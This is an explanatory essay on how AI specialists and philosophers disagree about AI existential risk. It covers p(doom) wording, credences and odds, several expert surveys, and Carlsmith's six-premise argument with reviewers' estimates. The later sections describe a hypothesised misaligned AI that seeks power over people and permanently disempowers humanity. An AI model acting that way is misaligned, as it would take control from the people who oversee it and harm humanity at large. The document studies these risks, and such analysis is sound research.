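# Reasonable disagreement about AI risk among AI specialists and philosophers

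## What the dispute is about and what "confident" means

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The worry is usually that people will turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it, two scenarios that Scribner (2026) describes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Informed people give answers across nearly the whole scale when asked how likely such a catastrophe is. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of the AI company AMI Labs, considers all such figures wild guesses but thinks the outcome is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

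People who use these numbers call them p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The phrase began as insiders' slang, but by the autumn of 2026 newspaper columnists such as Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, were explaining it to their readers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating p(doom) and that people who quote a figure have different outcomes in mind. The term also doesn't specify a time frame. Some of the apparent disagreement about AI risk therefore comes from people answering different questions, and anyone who wants to measure the remaining disagreement has to separate out that part first.

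### One name for several questions

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that public debate tends to treat as one. Extinction means no living human remains, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would not count. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses all meaningful influence over its own future with no realistic way of getting it back, which could happen while people stay numerous and prosperous. AI existential risk includes extinction and permanent disempowerment, and irreversible collapse seems close enough to count as well. "Loss of control" is a looser term, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's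 control with no clear path to regaining it. Such a situation could lead to an existential catastrophe without yet being one, since people may later find a way to regain control.

Speakers rarely say which of these they mean. One exception is Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction. He told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he means literally everyone on the planet dying. Others use "doom" for an AI takeover that leaves most people alive. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on a forum where people discuss the subject constantly, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is too small and self-selected to establish how common either usage is, but the poll shows that even people familiar with the term use it differently.

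A reader's comment under Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* illustrates how this can cause misunderstanding. Alice says that her p(doom) is 90%, because she thinks disempowerment is very likely. Bob thinks disempowerment is even more likely, at 95%, but he takes "doom" to mean everyone dying, so he answers 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob puts disempowerment at 5%. They expect similar futures and disagree about whether AI is worth building anyway, but their p(doom) figures make it look as though they disagree about what will happen.

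Deadlines cause as much confusion. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance at over 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a piece critical of such figures, quoted his sentence and a few lines later restated it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half. Someone who puts the risk at exactly 10% for the decade, and thinks each year is equally dangerous, should put it at a little over 4% by the end of 2030 and about 54% by the end of the century. Few people think the danger is spread so evenly, since most tie it to the arrival of some particular kind of AI, but the arithmetic shows roughly how much a deadline alone can change a number.

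Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Hubinger's company, has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. He included harm that people, organisations and states do with AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his remark beside a description of p(doom) as the risk of human extinction from losing control of AI, which is a much narrower event.

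The largest surveys word their questions more carefully. In 2023 researchers put several versions of the question to AI specialists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reprints one, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This matches the definition of AI existential risk almost word for word and sets no time limit.

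| Whose estimate | Figure | Outcome | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | a decade from September 2026 | Harford |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, including misuse | none in the remark | *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* |
| AI researchers in 2023 | 5% (median) | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | none | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
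| Automated forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook | under 5% | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Harford |

An average of those four figures would not estimate the probability of any particular event. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that estimates cannot be directly combined when they have different outcomes, time horizons or background conditions. A limited comparison is still possible, because if one event cannot happen without another, it cannot be more probable than the other. The death of all humans by 2036 would be a civilisation-scale catastrophe, so if Hubinger is consistent, he must put Amodei's event at over 10% as well, and he might put it far higher. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the two men agree, even though their figures overlap.

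The same rule can reveal a real disagreement that clearer definitions would not resolve. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will have killed more than a billion people by 2050. Someone with Hubinger's estimate must therefore put the chance of AI killing a billion people by 2050 above 10%, while the automated forecasters put it below 5% (assuming that their forecast includes death tolls above a billion).

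Then there are the conditions. King points out that a p(doom) may be the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, or within a couple of centuries, or that it does so *given* that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks), or given superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Leaving aside any danger from lesser systems, the unconditional figure is a product:

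P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom, given AGI)

Two people can both put the chance of an AGI disaster this century at 8% and still disagree sharply. One may think AGI has a 10% chance of arriving and an 80% chance of causing disaster if it does, while the other thinks it has an 80% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of then causing disaster. People who agree can also appear to disagree. If two people both give AGI a 20% chance of arriving and a 40% chance of causing disaster if it does, one may report the 40% conditional probability and the other the 8% overall probability.

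Estimates also depend on what people expect humanity to do about the danger. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* says that some optimists surely expect governments to ban or restrict the technology, in which case their optimism is no argument against restricting it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted the 2023 question for the audience at a Harvard event, adding a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded". The audience's median answer was about 50%. The change of wording may explain part of the difference from the researchers' answer, though the audience had also chosen to attend and answered more than two years later.

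### Credences and odds

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability p between 0 and 1. Odds express the same belief as the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 10% is 1 to 9, and 99% is 99 to 1.

Near the ends of the scale, a small change in percentage can be a large change in odds. Going from 99% to 99.99% adds less than one percentage point but raises the odds about a hundredfold, from 99 to 1 up to 9,999 to 1, while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. This matters because, by Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies your odds by how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence ten times as probable if disaster is coming as if it is not would raise a credence of 1% to about 9%, and one of 50% to about 91%. To bring Yampolskiy down from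 99.99% to even odds, the evidence would have to be 9,999 times as probable if humanity avoids disaster as if it does not. No evidence could change a credence of exactly 0 or 1.

### Extremity, precision and resilience

Someone who calls a forecaster "confident" may mean any of three things. Extremity is how close the forecaster's credence is to 0 or 1. Precision is whether the forecaster gives a single number or a range, though philosophers dispute whether a range can itself be a state of belief or only a vague report of one. Resilience is how little the credence would move in response to new evidence. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and resilience is the hardest to see because it can't be read off the number.

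For example, two people might each say that the chance of heads on a coin's next toss is 50%. One, the tester, has tossed the coin 198 times and seen 99 heads and 99 tails. The other, the newcomer, has never seen it before and has no idea whether it is fair, heavily weighted or double-headed. Statisticians describe such states of belief with a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible bias of the coin is. Two counts, a for heads and b for tails, determine its shape, and the credence in heads is a/(a + b). The newcomer starts at Beta(1,1), which treats every bias as equally plausible. The tester started there too, added one to the relevant count after each toss, and has reached Beta(100,100), so both have a credence of exactly one half.

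The coin then lands heads three times in a row. The tester's credence that the next toss will land heads rises to 103/203, or 50.7%, while the newcomer's rises to 4/5, or 80%. Before the tosses, their credences were equally far from the extremes and equally precise, and both would have accepted the same bets on the next toss. The tester would need to see 300 heads in a row to reach 80%.

Resilience is always relative to some kind of evidence. A few more tosses would barely change the tester's 50%, but news about where the coin came from might change it a lot. If a trustworthy friend told the tester that somebody had swapped the coin that morning, all those tosses would become irrelevant.

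Someone who has studied the arguments about AI risk for ten years and finds them evenly balanced might say 50%, and so might someone who first heard the question this morning. An extreme credence can also change easily. A person who says 1% because the idea sounds like science fiction might say 20% after an afternoon's reading. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who pioneered neural networks, gives 10% to 20%, which is far from certainty either way. According to Scribner, he also told CNN that anybody estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", which suggests he claims little resilience for the figure. Quoting the figure without that remark makes him sound surer than he is.

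### Whose estimates

Machine-learning researchers study and build systems that learn from data, which include most of what people now call AI. AI safety researchers do technical work on making such systems behave as intended and keeping them under human control. Both groups are AI specialists. People who already worry about AI have more reason to go into safety work, so a high average estimate of risk among safety researchers may partly reflect who enters the field.

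Philosophers are relevant to the dispute because some have written about AI risk directly and because the theory of how to handle disagreement is part of philosophy. There is much less evidence about their estimates of AI risk than about those of AI researchers, which limits any comparison between the two groups.

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Harford recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research made them known, insisted on tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford adds that waiting is not a wholly satisfactory way to check a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to score it if it came true. Superforecasters earned their record on questions whose outcomes could be scored, and it is uncertain how far their skill carries over to forecasting extinction.

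### What "reasonable" can mean

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that the state should not limit people's freedom based on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people ...". This is a test for laws, and it does not define what makes a person's belief about AI reasonable. The word "reasonable" has at least three senses.

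A person is reasonable in the weakest sense if she is blameless, meaning that she looked for evidence, thought honestly and took care. A juror who works patiently through a statistical argument and falls for a fallacy that the expert witness also missed is blameless, even though the evidence never supported her conclusion. A stricter sense requires her credence to lie within the range her evidence allows. If everything known about AI allowed any credence between 2% and 20%, then 3% and 15% would both pass and 70% would not, however conscientious its holder. The strictest sense requires her to hold the single credence her evidence supports. If evidence always supports exactly one credence, the last two senses are the same. A credence can be correct on the evidence whatever the outcome, just as 50% is the right credence for heads on a fair coin toss even if the coin lands tails.

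"Reasonable people disagree about AI risk" can therefore be a modest claim or a bold one, depending on what "reasonable" means. The modest claim is that someone at 1% and someone at 90% are both blameless, and the bold one is that the same evidence allows both numbers. The two people can both be correct only if their evidence differs. After the three heads, for example, the tester at 50.7% and the newcomer at 80% had each responded properly to what they had seen, if ignorance of a coin justifies the newcomer's starting point. The newcomer could close nearly all of the gap by asking to see the tester's notes.

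## How far AI specialists disagree with one another

Most of the evidence about how AI researchers differ over extinction comes from AI Impacts, a research group that asked them similar questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey was by far the largest, with 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported its results, first as a preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and then in a revised version in a peer-reviewed journal (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025). Newspapers usually quote the survey's median of 5%, but the individual answers varied widely.

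### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

Grace and colleagues tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They emailed 18,459 working addresses, and 15% of the recipients replied before the survey closed on 24 October 2023. Publishing AI research of any kind was enough to qualify, so the sample represents AI researchers in general rather than people who chose to work on AI's dangers.

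Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, picked at random. The general question, quoted above, was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause AI existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or comparably severe disempowerment. The control question was about a narrower cause of the same outcome, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The century question was the general one with "within the next 100 years" added.

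| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Width of the middle half | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points | 51% |
| Century | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points | 41% |

On the general question, the mean is about three times the median because a minority of high answers pulls it up. Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as in the survey. If the highest answer changes from 60% to 95%, the mean rises to 23.2% but the median stays at 5%. Low answers cannot offset the high ones, because an answer can be at most 5 points below the median but up to 95 points above it.

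The median and mean together show that the upper half of the 1,321 respondents must be quite worried. The lower half all answered 5% or less, so they contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean. The upper half must supply the other 13.7 points, so their average answer must be at least 27%. The middle half of the answers spans 19 points and begins between 0% and 5%, so it ends between 19% and 24%. Although the median is 5%, a quarter of the researchers therefore put the risk at 19% or more.

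Whether to quote the median or the mean depends on what you want the figure for. The median is the estimate of a researcher in the middle of the field. The mean is the probability you would reach by trusting every respondent equally and averaging their credences, and you would have to justify doing that.

Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question. They were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist one day, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Across the 2,704 answers, the median probability of the extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 42% of respondents put it below 5%, 38% put it at 10% or more, and one in ten put it at 25% or more.

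These answers suggest that most researchers take both very good and very bad outcomes seriously but disagree about how likely each is. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Dividing the field into obvious groups explains little of this disagreement. The median estimate for the chance of extinction was 5% among researchers in both universities and companies. It was 10% among those who took their first degree in Asia, and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. People who said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the risk had a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. The preprint also reports that, on the five-outcome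 question, 71% of the people who had thought most put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, which is inconsistent with the median of 5% it gives for the same group elsewhere. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about the risk may raise people's estimates, or that worried people may think about it more.

Researchers were just as divided about how fast AI should progress. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 27% the current speed and 38% faster. They agreed much more about research priorities, and 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more than it did.

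These results date from October 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since. But the previous big change, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, had surprisingly little effect on how dangerous researchers as a group thought AI was, even though they came to expect powerful AI much sooner. Their combined forecast for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. The mean answer to the general extinction question went from 15.7% to 16.2%, with a median of 5% both times, and the mean for extremely bad outcomes on the five-outcome question fell from 14% to 9%.

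### What researchers worry about most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey from University College London, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the replies named existential risk, which seems at first to contradict the results above.

Their sample was broader than the one AI Impacts used. They drew it from researchers whose papers were posted to an online archive in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, which included people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. They invited 99,516 of these researchers, offered no payment, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. About 5% of those invited finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260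 responses.

Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the open question. The team read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). One researcher wrote "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", while another wrote "Nothing, it's just a software."

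The figure of 3.4% depends partly on how the team defined its categories. It counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although AI Impacts included permanent disempowerment in its question. At most 8.4% of replies fell under any of the three headings, and the true figure may be lower because some replies fell under more than one.

This is compatible with a median of 5%, because a ranking of worries and a probability measure different things. A researcher who puts AI existential risk at 5% may also be nearly certain that fake videos will mislead voters, and if she can name only one worry, she may well choose the fake videos. If every AI researcher gave those answers, the London survey would have found nobody naming extinction first, and AI Impacts would still have found a median of 5%. Conversely, somebody who puts extinction at 1% might name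 it first because so much would be lost.

AI Impacts asked its own respondents about both. It showed 1,345 of them eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and the manipulation of public opinion ranked second, with 79%. No scenario about a powerful AI with the wrong goals made the top five. These researchers came from the same sample whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, and they ranked their worries much as the London respondents did.

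The London result counts against the idea that extinction dominates researchers' thinking. It may also cast doubt on the 5% estimate. You might expect someone who really believed that everyone had a one-in-twenty chance of dying or losing all power to worry about little else. If so, some of the answers may be numbers that people produced on request and would readily change. But people live with small chances of terrible things without making them their main worry, so the result falls well short of refuting the estimate.

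O'Donovan and colleagues also found a link between these worries and expectations about the technology. Of their respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). Specialists may therefore disagree about danger partly because they disagree about whether the dangerous kind of AI is coming.

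### The dispute over wording and selection

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich has objected that the wording and sample of the AI Impacts survey push its answers up. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction reveals little about how uncertain those researchers are or how they would describe the risks themselves. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also support work on such risks.

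Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, has defended its methods, and the journal version gives supporting evidence. To avoid attracting people with strong views, Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague about the subject and offered respondents $50 or a charity donation of the same amount. Most groups of researchers they compared replied at similar rates. More than 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it, so few can have dropped out when they reached the part about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which suggests that the survey did not mostly attract campaigners.

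This is a good answer to the suspicion that activists filled the sample, but it doesn't show what the other 85% would have said. If all of them would have answered the general question with less than 10%, the share at 10% or more would drop from 47% to about 7% of everyone contacted. If all of them would have answered 10% or more, the share would rise to 92%. Neither extreme is believable, and the checks make a large bias less likely, but the true share could still differ a good deal from 47%. The problem is worse for the London survey because a smaller fraction of its invitees replied, and its authors also assume some self-selection.

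The complaint about wording has better support, some of it from the survey itself. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is a special case of extinction caused by AI, so it cannot be more probable. Yet respondents gave the question about control a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%, compared with 5% and 16.2% for the general question. Different people answered the two questions, but the samples were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and the medians were also 10% and 5% in 2022. Perhaps mentioning loss of control suggests how the disaster would happen, and people find an outcome more likely when they can picture how it would come about.

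A far larger effect appeared in the questions about timing. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116, although these are nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues accept that such effects suggest that even the combined answer to a question is not an accurate guide. They also cite a study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times apart, depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower numbers when they first saw the odds of other rare events.

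Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training may keep their estimates from falling in the same way, and note that the respondents who had thought most about the risks gave higher numbers. That second point is weaker than it looks, because worry may have led those people to think about the risks. It would be better to run the experiment on AI researchers, showing half of them a list of rare events and their odds before asking for their estimates.

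Other surveys give some idea of how much the typical answer can vary. Grace and colleagues report that when a different team asked researchers the five-outcome question in 2019, the 524 participants gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 survey that did not ask for probabilities, 36% of 327 language-technology researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.

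The median has come out at 2%, 5% or 10%, depending on the year and the wording, so critics have good reason to distrust it. The spread of answers is much harder to explain away. All 1,321 people who answered the general question read the same words, so the wording cannot by itself explain why some of them wrote 1% and others 30%. They may have understood "severe disempowerment" differently, which would account for some of the gap. But the objection that the question pushes everybody's estimate upwards does not explain most of the differences between them.

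### Safety leaders and the Delphi panel

People who work on AI safety tend to give higher estimates. A survey of 59 AI safety leaders in February 2026 found a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. At least half of them therefore gave 25% or more, compared with only one in ten researchers on the AI Impacts five-outcome question. The comparison is rough because the wording of the question matters a lot and the group is small. The leaders also disagree among themselves. The less worried half all gave 25% or less, so the more worried half must average about 43% or more to bring the overall mean to 34%.

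Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned a more mixed group of 272 experts from 37 countries. The panel included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as technical researchers, so not all of its members were AI specialists. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The team recruited some participants through its own database and personal referrals, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) took part, and others through professional networks and a self-nomination form.

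The panel considered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those within their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That figure fell to 12% if organisations and governments took practical and affordable precautions.

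These are estimates of catastrophic harm, not extinction. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to things like democratic institutions. An AI-assisted crime wave that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify, so it is unsurprising that the panel's five-year figures exceed the AI Impacts median for all time.

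The experts' overall severity ratings in the study clustered around the middle level, "substantial" harm, but the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic harm. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment (AI pursuing goals that people did not intend), dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, which, unlike cybercrime, have no historical record on which to base an estimate. These differences remained after three rounds in which the experts read each other's reasons. The published interval around the 21.5%, from 16.9% to 26.4%, measures uncertainty about the panel's average, not the range of opinion within it.

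The team concedes that experts who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more concerned than other experts, and that experts may be especially concerned about the risks they specialise in. Both effects would raise the averages.

### Named researchers

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sincerely sign it. The number of signatories is therefore little evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

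On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and risking human extinction. Klainerman (2026) recounts the episode in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* and adds that other Anthropic researchers backed the warning. Evan Hubinger gave his figure of over 10% within a decade in the same month.

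Klainerman, a mathematician rather than an AI specialist, calls predictions that AGI will soon kill us all "irresponsible", though he offers no probability. He argues that today's systems improve at objectives people set for them, and that nobody has shown that one could keep improving itself without people or develop a new conceptual framework like those that produced calculus or quantum mechanics. Yann LeCun is the best-known AI specialist who is similarly skeptical.

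Some of these people's views are less unusual than they sound when compared with the survey results. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade implies more than 10% within a century, and 41% of the researchers who answered the century question said 10% or more. He is on the worried side of his field but has plenty of company, at least over the longer period. Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% is also within the ordinary range. LeCun has company too, since about 42% of researchers put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%. Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% is far outside the ordinary range, since nine researchers in ten put the chance of those outcomes below 25%.

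## How philosophers disagree, and how they compare with AI specialists

There seems to be no representative survey of how likely philosophers think an AI catastrophe is. The PhilPapers surveys record which positions professional philosophers accept or lean towards on the central questions of their subject, not how likely they think future events are. The available evidence on philosophers' views of AI risk is a poll from 2012–13 that reached only a few of them, a dozen reviews of one philosopher's report, and arguments by people who chose to write about the subject. This is far too little to establish what a typical philosopher thinks. It is more useful for finding out what philosophers disagree about, because some of them broke their estimates into parts.

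### The poll of 2012–13

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Müller and Bostrom reported a poll of four groups. They asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human, and then to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, much as AI Impacts did later. The worst outcome was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

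| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
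| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |

The philosophy and theory group is the closest the poll comes to a sample of philosophers, but it is only a rough approximation. Only 20 of the poll's 170 responses came from people who gave philosophy as their main discipline, compared with 107 from computer scientists. So even if all 20 belonged to this group, more than half of its 43 respondents came from other fields.

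*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a later blog post, summarises the poll as about 20% for people in "philosophy of AI or other very speculative fields" and about 7% for technical researchers. The 7% is right, since it averages the Greek researchers' 6% and the most cited authors' 8%. The 20% appears to combine the philosophy and theory group with participants in the general intelligence conferences, whose pooled responses average about 22%. But Müller and Bostrom say that the vast majority of those conference participants did technical work. The poll's best figure for philosophers is therefore 18%, and its highest figure came from a mostly technical group.

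The poll may reflect who attends conferences on the future of AI more than what philosophers think. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the two groups drawn from them knew who was asking, and some skeptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his criticism of AI research and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. If all 45 people in the philosophy and theory group who didn't reply had answered 0%, the group's mean would have been about 9%. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents from two of the groups, but only three then answered.

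Different expectations about the technology don't explain much of the gap between the philosophy and theory group and the most cited authors. The median respondent in the philosophy and theory group expected an even chance of human-level machines by 2048, and the median respondent among the most cited authors expected one by 2050. Their median estimates of the chance that machines would greatly surpass people within thirty years of reaching human level were 60% and 50%. Yet the philosophy and theory group gave existential catastrophe, on average, more than twice the probability. Müller and Bostrom put their raw data on a companion website, but the paper gives only averages for this question, which don't show how much the members of each group disagreed with one another.

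### Carlsmith's argument in six premises

A report by Joe Carlsmith, who trained as a philosopher, offers a better way to locate the disagreement. He drafted *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) in April 2021, as an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He argued that people might build AI systems that seek power, and then lose control of them. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The labels below come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), in which Thorstad argues against Carlsmith's argument.

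| Premise | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Power-seeking | Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
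| Disempowerment | The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Because each estimate assumes the premises above it, their product is the probability that all six are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith called these numbers subjective and unstable. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that didn't fit the premises exactly, and that a later deadline would raise the total further. He has since revised his estimate to more than 10%. Because the original estimate was a product of six numbers, modest increases in several of them could double it. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would be enough.

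Open Philanthropy asked various people to review the draft, and twelve let it publish their probabilities. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are academic philosophers. Neel Nanda and Nate Soares work on AI safety. One anonymous reviewer was a software engineer on an AI research team, and another was an academic computer scientist. The other four are better known for work on AI policy, strategy or forecasting.

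| Reviewer | Field | Possibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein | philosophy | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Tarsney | philosophy | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | philosophy | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Thorstad | philosophy | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
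| Soares | technical | 85% | no answer | 95% | 95% for the last three together | | | over 77% |
| Nanda | technical | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Engineer | technical | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Computer scientist | technical | over 99% | 50% | no answer | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| Kokotajlo | policy or forecasting | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
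| Lifland | policy or forecasting | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Aschenbrenner | policy or forecasting | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | policy or forecasting | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |

(The computer scientist's figure for Possibility is ambiguous in the original, and the one for Catastrophe may rest on a misreading of the premise.)

The estimates in the final column don't clearly separate the philosophers from the technical reviewers. Both groups include someone who thinks the risk is negligible, someone at 2% and someone around 10%. No philosopher gives an estimate comparable to Soares's, but this is weak evidence of a difference between the groups, since each has only four people and Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask.

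Wallace's overall estimate was 2% and Levinstein's was 12%. Nearly all of their disagreement is about whether anyone will be able to build the relevant machines by 2070, rather than about how dangerous AI is. Wallace gave that a 10% chance and Levinstein 75%. For the four premises between Possibility and Catastrophe, both men's estimates multiply to about 17%.

The gap between Levinstein and Thorstad has a different source, their disagreement about what the technology would do. Both gave Possibility 75%, and Thorstad was slightly more willing than Levinstein to call the loss of human power a catastrophe. Levinstein's overall estimate was still about 600,000 times Thorstad's. He thought Alignment difficulty 650 times as probable and Disempowerment 100 times as probable, which together account for a factor of 65,000.

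The technical reviewers were closer to one another on Possibility, where all of them answered 65% or more (assuming the table reflects what the computer scientist meant). They disagreed about what would happen once such systems existed. The engineer expected people to learn from early accidents, and so gave Power-seeking only 10%. Soares expected warnings to come too late to help, or people to respond poorly to them. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure "much too low".

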